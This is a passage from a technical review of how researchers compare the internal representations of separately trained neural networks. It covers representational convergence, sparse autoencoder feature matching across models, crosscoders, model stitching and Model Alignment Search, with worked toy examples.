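Only the comparisons in the first and last rows and those between seeds are directly relevant to two models of one prediction task, because they keep the task and the training data the same. The comparisons between seeds also keep the design the same. The last row suggests that data can matter more than architecture, but the two eSEN models differed in more than the examples they saw. The correct energies in their datasets came from different versions of the quantum-mechanical calculation, so the models were learning slightly different functions.

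The second row shows that the task matters even when the pictures are the same. The datasets in the third row were all large web collections, but a narrow dataset can make a difference. Among four other models that differed only in their training pictures, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, about half the score of those trained on varied objects. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), which compares models that learn to predict the same environment, also finds signs of convergence but reports that architecture limits it.

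None of these studies isolates the effect of the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 have different tokenisers, so Wolfram and Schein's results show that the same inputs can be neighbours in two models that don't share a tokeniser. Sharing one might still make the models more alike. A direct test would be to train two language models on the same text with different tokenisers, although they would then have slightly different tasks because they would be predicting different units of text.

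The inputs can produce similarity too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain all the similarity, because a representation also depends on the input data. This effect seems small in Mahner and colleagues' study, where untrained networks and raw pixels scored close to the minimum.

### Do better models agree more?

Huh and colleagues found that better vision models had more similar representations. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, found the same with a different measure. They reduced each model's activations for a set of natural photographs to 300 dimensions, then used linear regression to predict one model's activations from another's. The predictions were better between models with higher accuracy on ImageNet.

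They link this to local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which activations vary within a small neighbourhood. On a line, doubling the radius around a point takes in about twice as many neighbours. On a surface, it takes in about four times as many. One can therefore estimate the dimension from the distances to an input's K nearest neighbours, T₁ to T_K:

dimension = 1 / (average of log(T_K / Tⱼ) over j = 1, …, K − 1).

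The estimated local dimension is about 1 for three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, and about 1.9 for distances 1, 1.41 and 2. Yu and colleagues used larger neighbourhoods, typically of 100 inputs, and averaged the estimates over the inputs. Models with a lower local dimension were more accurate, more similar to the best-performing model and better at predicting human brain activity. The relationship weakened as the neighbourhoods grew, which fits the finding that agreement is mainly local. However, this is a correlation, and activations that vary in fewer directions may simply be easier to predict by regression.

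Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation between how widely a model's dimensions recur and either its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) or its size (0.08). The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the studies compared models differently. Huh and colleagues compared models of similar ability, Yu and colleagues compared each model with the best one, and Mahner and colleagues compared each model with all the others, good and bad. Good models could resemble one another without resembling the collection as a whole. Mahner and colleagues also gave all 50 dimensions equal weight, whereas regression gives more weight to the directions that vary most.

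Among the scientific models, those with smaller errors in predicting energies had representations closer to those of the most accurate model. Edamadaka and colleagues also found that a measure based on all the distances between inputs closely tracked CKNNA on small molecules, which seems to conflict with the claim that only neighbourhoods converge. They did not use Gröger and colleagues' later correction, but they sampled 50,000 inputs from most of their datasets, so chance should have contributed little to their scores.

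The one exception was a model called MACE-OFF, which predicted the energies of small molecules accurately but had a representation unlike those of the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, since one of the other models did much better on a more varied test.

### Agreement on a shortcut

Models could agree because they have all learned the same shortcut. In Wolfram and Schein's ice-climbing example, many of the texts that both models grouped together ended by asking readers to follow someone on Twitter. (They found no such superficial feature in the later layers, but could not rule one out.)

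*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) frames this worry as the disjunction problem from philosophy. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, an activation that occurs with cows also occurs with grass. It could represent cows, grass or "cows or grass", and a measure of how activations vary together cannot show which. The paper concludes that anyone relying on the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking a spurious correlation for a genuine representation of the world.

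Models can have similar representations even when they perform poorly. When Edamadaka and colleagues gave materials models large molecules unlike anything in their training data, nearly all of them performed poorly. Yet their overall representations scored as more alike than they had on familiar materials, because the models all lacked much of the same information. The models now clustered by architecture instead of by training data.

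Mahner and colleagues' results make it less likely that shortcuts explain everything. People could interpret nearly all of the most common dimensions, which usually corresponded to kinds of object, but found no pattern in 78% of the rarest. The common dimensions also better predicted human judgements of similarity and the activity of macaque neurons. However, researchers build and keep the models that do what people find useful, and this selection may itself favour human-like representations.

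Huh and colleagues accept that a system built for one purpose might do best with a shortcut, and they limit their argument to systems that are good at many tasks. Predicting web text arguably counts as many tasks, but labelling a few kinds of picture doesn't, so their hypothesis gives little reason to expect two narrow classifiers to learn the same representations.

A shortcut that two networks share isn't necessarily a problem when matching them. If two classifiers both recognise cows by the grass around them, it is correct to match them, even though neither has learned much about cows. It would be wrong to match one of them with a classifier that relies on shape, but a high similarity score on ordinary photographs could lead researchers to do so.

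## Can sparse features be matched where units cannot?

Only a few percent of the neurons in GPT-2 have a close counterpart in a copy trained from another seed. Superposition is one likely reason, because two networks can pack the same features into their units in different ways.

### The same features, packed differently

Suppose that two networks, D and E, each have a layer of two units that encodes four features. The features are rare, so only one is active at a time, always with strength 1. The networks arrange them differently:

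| Active feature | Activation of D | Activation of E |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Car | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Tree | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Boat | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

D's first unit is positive for cats and negative for trees, while E's first unit is positive for cats and negative for cars. Over these four inputs, each unit in D has a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 with each unit in E, so even the best pairing of units has an average correlation of only 0.5. The best linear map from one layer to the other explains only half of the variance, and CKA is also 0.5. But anyone who knows how the features are arranged can identify the active one from either network's activations.

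Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate how much superposition lowers the correlation between matched units. If a unit in one network encodes a single feature and its best partner mixes n independent features equally, their correlation is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features.

### Unpacking the features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list. It has a layer of units called latents, each of which ideally stands for one feature:

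fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ), x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

The encoder direction eᵢ and the bias bᵢ determine how strongly latent i responds to x. The decoder direction dᵢ is what the latent then contributes to the reconstruction x̂. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x),

averaged over many activations. The first term favours accurate reconstructions. The second, known as an L1 penalty, favours reconstructions that use few latents, and λ sets the balance between the two. The decoder directions usually have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could evade the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening dᵢ to compensate. A common variant, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the k most active latents.

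Four latents are enough for network D. Their encoder and decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and their biases are zero. When the tree feature is active, D's activation is (−1, 0), so the third latent outputs 1 and the others output 0. An SAE for E uses the same four directions but assigns them to different features. The tree latents in the two SAEs have a correlation of 1, as do the other three pairs of latents. ReLU makes this possible, since no linear map could separate the features.

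The method depends on the features being sparse. If a cat and a tree appear together, D's activation is (0, 0), and no SAE can recover either. Longon and colleagues prove a general version of the positive result. An ideal recovery method gives a perfect one-to-one match if the two networks' activations are linear mixtures of the same features, few enough features are active at once, and the mixtures keep sparse combinations distinct. Real SAEs are not ideal, so whether they help has to be tested experimentally.

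### Does unpacking improve the match?

Longon and colleagues first tested this on toy networks that compressed 64 features, each active 10% of the time, into 8, 16 or 32 units and then reconstructed them. They could read from the weights which features each unit encoded, and confirmed that networks trained from two seeds packed their shared features differently. Almost no unit had a counterpart in the other network with a correlation above 0.5.

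They then trained a separate SAE on each network and recomputed the soft matching score using latents instead of units. The score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units, approaching 1 with 32 units, where both seeds encoded nearly all the features. With 8 units it fell. Longon and colleagues suspect this was because the two seeds had kept different features, and SAEs can't create a match for features that only one network has.

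The results for real image classifiers were less consistent. Longon and colleagues compared two seeds of a ResNet-50 and two of a vision transformer. Using SAE latents instead of units raised the score at both layers they tested in the transformer and at the deep layer of the ResNet, but lowered it at the ResNet's intermediate layer. They suggest that this layer has less superposition, so the errors the SAE introduces outweigh its benefit.

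Linear regression showed a similar trade-off. One network's latents generally predicted the other network's units better than the first network's units did. But predicting latents from latents usually worked worse than predicting units from units, perhaps because the errors of two SAEs add up. Nobody knows the true features of these classifiers, so Longon and colleagues can't rule out that the SAEs constructed new representations instead of uncovering shared ones.

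*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* reports that two models usually agreed more about each input's ten nearest neighbours when the comparison used SAE latents, especially if the models handled different kinds of data. There were exceptions among image models trained on several kinds of data.

### Matching the features of two language models

The most direct way to compare two language models is to train an SAE on each, run both models on the same text, and pair latents whose activations are correlated. As with individual units, this works even if the models use unrelated coordinates, because it compares responses to inputs rather than directions in activation space.

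Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used such pairs to ask a further question: do the features have similar geometric relations to one another in both models? Their procedure has four steps:

1. Pair each latent in one SAE with the most correlated latent in the other.
2. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces and the like, pairs whose strongest activations share no keyword, and pairs that reuse a latent.
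3. List the decoder directions of the remaining latents in two tables, with matched features in the same row.
4. Compare the tables using RSA and SVCCA, a version of CCA that first drops directions with little variance. Repeat with random pairings to see what score to expect by chance.

For one pair of middle layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the matched features had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Their RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairings scored close to zero. The features' directions were therefore strongly linearly related, but the distances between them agreed much less. Groups of related features could also match well. In Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, 24 emotion features scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairings within the group.

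These scores describe only the features that passed the filters, which typically left about 20% of the pairs, and only 7% for two versions of Llama 3. These percentages don't estimate how many features the models share, because the filters also remove duplicates and features for punctuation. Comparing the scores with random pairings also doesn't show what training contributed. Lan and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that SAEs can produce similarly interpretable features from a transformer with random weights, although these features tend to respond to single tokens.

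### A transformer and a Mamba model

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) designed their comparison to separate several sources of mismatch. They used Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates at every token. Both models were trained on the same text and use the same tokeniser.

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. For each Pythia latent, they found the highest correlation with any Mamba latent across a million tokens. They then repeated the search with a second Pythia seed in place of Mamba, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia model.

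| What Pythia's latents were compared with | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same model | SAE training | 0.806 |
| SAEs on another Pythia seed | SAE training, model seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | SAE training, model training, architecture | 0.681 |

More than 55% of Pythia's SAE latents had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. The best partner was usually at a similar relative depth. A random SAE with the same number of latents and the same sparsity would have an average best correlation above 0.196 less than 1% of the time. For individual neurons in the two architectures, the average best correlation was only 0.291.

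The average score for Pythia and Mamba is 0.319 below perfect. Most of that gap, 0.194, appears even when both SAEs come from the same model. Changing the model's seed adds 0.081, and changing the architecture adds another 0.044. These differences are only a rough guide to the causes. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia latent had twice as many possible partners in Mamba, which may hide some of the effect of architecture.

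The best matches were mostly simple features, such as a particular word, prefix or punctuation mark. More abstract features had lower correlations. Two latents may respond to the same theme but react more strongly to different examples of it, so a moderate correlation could mean either a shared abstract feature or two different ones. Wang and colleagues therefore could not identify any feature specific to one architecture. Below a correlation of about 0.2, most features were hard to interpret.

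### The same circuit for induction?

Wang and colleagues also compared how the two architectures continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, both models tend to predict B. In a transformer, a head in an earlier layer brings information about A to the position of B, and an induction head uses that information to predict B.

To find the corresponding steps in Mamba, Wang and colleagues changed B in the first part of the text and recorded the resulting activations. They then inserted these activations into a run on the original text, one path at a time. Replacing the running state at layer 17 lowered the score for B the most. Replacing it at layer 20 had a smaller effect, and replacing it at other layers had almost none.

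Further replacements showed how the information reached layer 17. Each Mamba layer includes a convolution, which mixes the last few tokens. At the token after B, the convolution in layer 17 combined A with B and passed the result into the running state. When A appeared again, the model used that state to predict B.

Wang and colleagues conclude that both models implement the same induction algorithm. This is true if the algorithm is described only as "store which token followed A, then look it up", but Mamba stores the pair one token later than it needs to. Wang and colleagues don't know why, though they saw the same delay in a preliminary look at another task. They also acknowledge that the comparison is qualitative. It matches the steps of the two circuits without measuring how similar the circuits are.

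### How repeatable are the features?

An SAE is itself a network trained from a random start. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much that random start matters. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, varying only the SAEs' seeds.

Because both SAEs were trained on the same model, Paulo and Belrose could compare their directions without mapping one coordinate system to another. They ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. 42% of the latents were shared. For larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

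Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. These latents tended to respond rarely, but many were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

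TopK SAEs also depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. This helps reconcile Paulo and Belrose's figures with the average correlation of 0.806 that Wang and colleagues found between two sets of SAEs on one model. Wang and colleagues mainly used the more stable ReLU type. They also let several latents share a partner and searched every layer, so each latent had many more chances of a good match.

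Two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well without finding the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of its features strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

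The amount of data could therefore greatly affect comparisons between models. Lan and colleagues saw signs of this. With SAEs they had trained on 100 million tokens, only 2% to 4% of the pairs passed their filters, compared with 20% to 30% for publicly available SAEs, some of which were trained on about 8 billion tokens.

However, more data does not guarantee that SAEs will learn the same features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two training runs converge on the same features if, among other conditions, the training objective has only one best set of features and training finds it. If several sets are equally good, runs with different seeds may learn different ones.

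*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) explains some of the disagreement. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, features that vary with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and they cluster in small subspaces that do recur. For example, two SAEs might describe the same three-dimensional subspace, one with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other with (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Each direction's best match has a cosine similarity of 0.67, so none would count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's threshold.

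SAE instability limits one-to-one matching between models in practice. If only 42% of features recur across SAEs trained on the same model, a similar share between two models is no evidence that the models differ. An unmatched feature is therefore weak evidence of a difference. A close match is more informative, because instability makes close matches harder to find.

One response is to make SAEs more stable. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes tying each encoder direction to its decoder direction by requiring eᵢ·dᵢ = 1, which leaves training fewer ways to reach different solutions. Another response is to check what the matched features do. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether editing matched features from two SAEs affects the output in the same way. In the image model DINOv2, a larger share of pairs passed this test at layer 11 than at layer 6.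 The paper recommends reporting this share alongside the number of pairs with similar decoder directions.

### One dictionary for both networks

Researchers can avoid matching two lists of features by learning a single list for both networks. Lindsey and colleagues introduced such a method, the crosscoder, in 2024. For D and E, a crosscoder takes both networks' activations on the same input and computes one set of latents, each with a separate decoder direction for each network:

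fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᴰ·xᴰ + eᵢᴱ·xᴱ + bᵢ), x̂ᴰ = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴰ, x̂ᴱ = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴱ.

Leaving out the constant offsets in the reconstructions, the loss is

‖xᴰ − x̂ᴰ‖² + ‖xᴱ − x̂ᴱ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴰ‖ + ‖dᵢᴱ‖).

If a latent's decoder directions are long for both networks, the feature appears to be shared. If the direction for one network has a length near zero, the feature appears to belong only to the other. The dictionary needs only one latent for trees, even though D and E encode trees in different directions.

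The penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one network. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 1 to D's activations and one of length 0.1 to E's. If the crosscoder reconstructs a vector of true length a with length c, the loss is (a − c)² + λc, which is lowest at c = a − λ/2, or at c = 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.3, the reconstructed length is 0.85 for D and 0 for E, so the feature looks as if it exists only in D.

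The penalty also does not push training to merge two latents that stand for the same feature. It is the same whether trees have one latent for D and another for E or a single shared latent, because it adds up the same two lengths in both cases. Training can therefore produce two features that appear network-specific instead of one shared feature.

Minder and colleagues (2025) found both problems in crosscoders that compared a base language model with its chat version. They developed a way to measure how strongly each latent is really present in each model. They also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs. BatchTopK doesn't shrink weak contributions the way L1 does, and two latents for one feature take up two of the limited places, so training favors merging them. The switch substantially reduced the number of false differences.

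Wang and colleagues warn that if two models encode the same abstract feature but respond most strongly to different examples of it, a crosscoder may represent it with two latents. This is another source of false differences, and changing the penalty may not remove it.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2026) applies crosscoders to checkpoints from a single training run to track when linguistic features appear and disappear. Checkpoints are easier to compare than separately trained networks because later ones inherit much from earlier ones.

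Several methods are meant for models that differ more. *SharedSAE* (2026) gives each language model its own encoder and decoder but one shared list of latents. To handle different tokenisers, it divides each text into stretches that contain the same characters for every model. For each stretch, it adds up each latent's normalised activations across the models and keeps the k latents with the largest totals. Every model therefore uses the same latents, but with its own activation strengths.

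Because both models jointly determine which latents are used, their agreement is partly a product of the method. A shared latent could join two features that merely tend to occur together, such as cows in one model and grass in the other. SharedSAE reduces this problem by using only one randomly chosen model to select the latents half of the time. There is better evidence of a shared feature if each model on its own still selects the same latents on new text, especially text that mentions cows without grass.

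*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a private set of latents for each model. Its loss encourages the shared latents to respond alike across models and discourages the private ones from dominating the reconstruction. This allows for real differences between models, but which features count as shared depends partly on how strongly the loss favours sharing.

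For image models, Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) proposed *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, in which a single SAE takes activations from any of several models and reconstructs the activations of any other. This is a more demanding test than reconstructing each model's activations from themselves, because the latents that one model activates must also carry enough information to predict the other model's activations.

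In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues (2026) built a set of latents shared by models of both images and text. On Open Images, a collection of labelled photographs, they report a Jaccard similarity of 0.80 between concepts across models, more than three times that of earlier methods. They also used the shared latents to locate objects from a text description with a model trained only on images.

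### The same features up to a rotation?

A much stronger claim appeared in 2026 in *Features of SAEs are universal*, a LessWrong post by independent researcher Jordan McCann. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) argues that separately trained transformers learn the same features in residual streams that differ only by a rotation, and that this rotation looks completely random.

The main experiment used nine seeds of Pythia-70m. McCann applied an SAE trained on one seed to the activations of another and measured explained variance. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, 0 is no better than always predicting the mean, and a negative score is worse. The average score was negative at every layer from the second onwards. McCann then used a single batch of activations to find the rotation that best fitted one seed to the other. After rotation, the SAE's scores rose to between 0.85 and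 0.99.

SAEs fail without a map, as expected, because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary in principle. The success of a rotation is more interesting, because a rotation preserves all distances and angles. To test whether the rotations were random, McCann measured their distance from the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged. The average distance was 31.99, and the expected distance for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is √(2 × 512) = 32. The rotations' eigenvalues, which describe the angles by which they turn different planes, also followed the distribution expected of random rotations.

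A reconstruction can be good even when the features don't match, as with networks D and E. Their activations consist of the same four vectors, so D's SAE reconstructs all of E's activations perfectly without any rotation. But its tree latent responds to E's cars and its car latent to E's trees. McCann also reports that random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98. The rotation may therefore raise the score mainly by lining up the directions in which the two networks vary most. A stronger test would be to check whether matched latents respond to the same inputs after the rotation.

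Before any rotation, 98% of the SAE features had a counterpart in the other seed with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average best similarity on Pythia was between 0.91 and 0.93. These figures are hard to reconcile with the two sets of directions being related only by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, which should give best matches nearer 0.2. Perhaps the SAEs started from the same random directions and many of these changed little in training. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, shared a seed, and they suspect that this explains another study's success in matching features between layers. Repeating McCann's experiment with independently seeded SAEs would help settle the question.

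McCann set several passing thresholds in advance, released the code and invited scrutiny, particularly of the claim about randomness. The largest model had about 70 million parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

Some of McCann's tests also count against the idea that the seeds differ only by a rotation. McCann aligned five seeds of a much smaller transformer that tracks nested brackets, then used the effect of each component in one network to predict the effect of the corresponding component in another. If the networks had been the same apart from their coordinates, the predictions should have been nearly perfect. The pass mark was a correlation of 0.99, but the actual correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69.

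## Can one network work with the other's internal states?

Stitching directly tests whether one network can use another's activations, whereas similarity scores and matched features show only what the two networks' activations have in common. It feeds the activations of one network, the sender, through a map and into the later layers of the other, the receiver. If the combined network still does the task, the receiver can use something that the sender computed, though it is harder to say what.

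### How to stitch two networks

The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut both networks. Keep the sender's layers up to the cut, which turn an input x into activations f(x), and the receiver's layers after its own cut, which turn activations into an output. Hold all of their weights fixed.
2. Join the two halves with a map T, usually an affine one. The stitched network computes g(T(f(x))), where g stands for the receiver's later layers.
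3. Fit T on training inputs.
4. Run the stitched network on new inputs and compare its performance with the receiver's own.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares two common ways to fit the map T. Task-loss matching adjusts T until the stitched network gives the right answers. Direct matching brings T(f(x)) as close as possible to the receiver's own activations on x, without using the answers. In either case, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* points out, T has to be flexible enough to represent non-trivial maps without giving the stitched network more capacity than its two halves have together.

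Network A from the first section can serve as the sender and network C as the receiver. A computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and C computes 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 10. The map sends A's activations (a₁, a₂) to (a₁, a₁ − a₂ + 10).

| Input x | A's activations | After the map | C's own activations | Stitched output | C's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (4, 0) | (4, 14) | (4, 14) | 4 | 4 |
| −3 | (0, 3) | (0, 7) | (0, 7) | 3 | 3 |
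| −20 | (0, 20) | (0, −10) | (0, 0) | 20 | 10 |

In the last row, the stitched network does better than the receiver. Stitching sets C's second unit to −10, a value the unit can never output itself because ReLU is never negative, and C's output layer happens to turn that value into the right answer. A stitched network can succeed by giving the receiver activations that the receiver never produces on its own.

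### Early results

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015 for image classifiers. Networks trained on different sets of photographs could exchange early layers with little loss of accuracy, but later layers less easily. In 2021, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak stitched networks that had the same architecture but different random seeds or training methods. The stitched networks usually lost little accuracy, and early layers from a network trained on more data could improve a weaker network.

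*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) similarly found that a single affine layer was enough to closely match networks trained from different seeds. Its experiments joined pairs of face-trained image classifiers from the Inception family, and also joined a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of faces.

These results show that the receiver can answer correctly using the sender's activations. They also seemed to show that separately trained networks learn interchangeable representations, but later work found that getting correct answers this way is surprisingly easy.

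### Why a working stitch can mislead

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, extended the method to layers of different shapes and networks of different architectures. In small ResNets, they reached high accuracy by stitching a late layer of the sender to a much earlier layer of the receiver. They suggested that the map produced different activations that led to similar results, rather than reproducing the receiver's usual activations.

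The same thing can happen with A and C. Suppose the sender's layer is A's final output, the single number y = |x|, and the receiver's layer is C's hidden layer. The map that sends y to (0, 10 − y) makes C's output layer compute 2 × 0 − (10 − y) + 10, which is y, so the stitched network is always right. But on the input 4, it gives C the activations (0, 6), which C normally has on the input −4. This happens because A's output doesn't include the sign of x, which C's hidden layer normally keeps. Task-loss matching can't detect the missing sign, because 4 and −4 have the same answer. Direct matching would detect it, because C's true activations on 4 are (4, 14).

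Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) took the objection further in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They stitched together classifiers with very different biases. They also successfully stitched models trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, into classifiers of handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs.

Even noise can work as the receiver's input if it depends on the label. For example, the sender might turn each picture of a digit into a random vector drawn from that digit's own cluster. An affine map can send the centres of the ten clusters to any ten places, provided that the centres span nine dimensions, so it can send each cluster to a place that the receiver classifies correctly. The vectors hold no information about strokes or loops, but the receiver can classify them without it because the sender has already separated the classes.

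*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the problem to a failure to account for invariances, the changes to an input that leave a network's response the same. The cow classifiers described earlier, one relying on shape and the other on grass, both put the cows in ordinary photographs in one cluster, so an affine map can join the two networks. Ordinary stitching doesn't test the networks on cows standing on sand, where they could disagree.

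### Controls that make the test stricter

Several controls can help to rule out these explanations:

| Control | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Stitch from a sender with random weights | Learning done by the map itself |
| Fit the map to the receiver's activations instead of the labels | Activations that the receiver doesn't normally have |
| Compare individual outputs, including mistakes | Senders that hold little more than the label |
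| Change one cue at a time in the test inputs | Senders that rely on a different cue |

The first control, which compares the trained sender with a random one, comes from *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025). A random layer can preserve a lot of information about the input, so task-loss matching may learn part of the task from it. If a stitch from a random sender is 70% accurate and one from a trained sender is 90% accurate, most of that accuracy can be explained without what the trained sender learned. But this control would not detect the problem with the clustered noise, because the noise already separates the classes and would probably do much better than a random network.

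Individual outputs are more useful there. If the receiver misclassifies one badly written 4 as a 9, a faithful stitch should tend to reproduce that mistake. Noise that encodes only the correct label contains nothing to distinguish that picture from any other 4.

Direct matching has its own weakness, because it penalises errors in proportion to their size, even in directions that don't affect the receiver's output, and may fail to match small directions that do. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* proves that strong kernel alignment, measured by the family that includes CKA, can bound the error of a stitched network. But the error can also be small without strong alignment, as the stitch from A's output to C shows.

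### Swapping part of a state

A stitch replaces all of the receiver's activations at the cut, so it can't show what each part of them does. An interchange intervention replaces only part of them. Within a single network, the experimenter runs the network on a base input and a source input, replaces part of the base activation with the same part of the source activation, and lets the network continue. The experimenter has to predict the output in advance from a hypothesis about what that part represents.

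Suppose the hypothesis is that A's second unit holds the negative part of x, and that the output is the positive part plus the negative part. The base input is 4, with activations (4, 0), and the source input is −3, with activations (0, 3). Replacing the second unit's base activation with its source activation gives (4, 3). No input produces these activations, but the hypothesis still predicts an output of 4 + 3 = 7, which is what A outputs.

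The test extends to two networks if the inserted value comes from C. On −3, C's second unit is 7, but C's activations encode the negative part as c₁ − c₂ + 10, which is 3. Inserting 3 into A gives the predicted output of 7, whereas inserting the second unit's value directly would give 11. The swap also works in reverse. Giving C a negative part of 3 on the input 4, while keeping its positive part, means setting its second unit to 4 − 3 + 10 = 11. C then outputs 8 − 11 + 10 = 7.

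### Model Alignment Search

For trained networks, someone has to find the part to swap. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, adapts a method called distributed alignment search, which looks for the variables of a simple program inside one network. The new method, MAS, learns an invertible matrix Rᵢ for each network i, made up of a rotation and an overall scale. The matrices carry the networks' activations into a common coordinate system, in which some coordinates form the shared subspace. A swap from network j into network i produces

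v = Rᵢ⁻¹[(I − D)Rᵢhᵢ + DRⱼhⱼ],

where hᵢ is the activation of the receiving network, hⱼ is that of the source network, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each shared coordinate and a 0 for the rest. The first term keeps what the receiving network has outside the shared subspace, the second supplies the new values, and Rᵢ⁻¹ turns the result back into an activation that network i can use.

For example, two networks might each count objects and then respond once per object. The first stores its state as (count, phase), where phase is 0 while it counts and 1 while it responds. The second stores the same information as (−phase, count).

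1. The first network has counted 5 objects, so its state is (5, 0). The second is responding and has 2 responses left, so its state is (−1, 2).
2. R₁ leaves the first state alone. R₂ turns the second through a right angle, giving (2, 1). Both are now in the order (count, phase).
3. Replace the shared coordinate, the count, to get (5, 1).
4. Undo R₂, which gives (−1, 5). The second network should now respond five more times.

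MAS keeps the networks' weights fixed and trains the matrices on examples of the behaviour a successful swap would produce. It uses four kinds of swap: from the first network to the second, from the second to the first, and within each network. Grant reports the lowest success rate of the four. A trial succeeds only if the network gets every predictable token right after the swap. MAS is harder to satisfy than a stitch because R₁ and R₂ can't discard information and the same matrices have to work in every direction.

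### Counting in recurrent networks and transformers

Grant tested MAS on small networks that had to reproduce a quantity. Each sequence contains 1 to 20 objects and then a trigger, after which the network has to produce the same number of response tokens and stop. The networks were two-layer transformers and two kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, which carry a state from token to token. All were more than 99.99% accurate, and there were two seeds for each version of the task.

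MAS could exchange all the information relevant to behaviour between recurrent networks trained from different seeds. In GRUs trained on a version of the task with separate tokens for objects and responses, it could also exchange the count alone. In transformers, its success rate was 0.961 on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens, but only 0.087 on the activations after the first layer.

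Similarity scores for the same first-layer activations in the transformers were much higher, with RSA at 0.78 and CKA at 0.96. Grant explains the low MAS score by citing earlier work on these tasks, which found that the transformers keep no running count. At each step they look back at the whole sequence and solve the problem again, so changing a value in a single state has little effect on what follows.

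The low score is therefore weak evidence that the two transformers work differently, since both may recount in the same way. The reported score is the lowest of the four directions, and swaps within one transformer would fail for the same reason as swaps between two. One should check that swaps work within each network before treating a failed swap between them as evidence that they differ. A later version of the study also swaps a run of consecutive states, which suits networks that repeatedly use earlier states.

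The restriction to rotations can also cause failures. In network C, the difference between the two units depends only on the negative part of x. Suppose the difference from a run on −3 replaces the difference in a run on 4, while the sum of the units, which is the coordinate at right angles to the difference, stays the same. C's activations become (5.5, 12.5) and its output is 8.5, when it should be 7. The earlier swap worked because it could use coordinates that aren't at right angles.

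### Where MAS and stitching disagree

Grant also trained GRUs on a version of the task in which one token stands for both objects and responses. A direct linear map, the equivalent of a stitch, could transfer the count between two of these GRUs, but MAS could not. Earlier work had failed to find an interchangeable count even inside a single GRU of this type.

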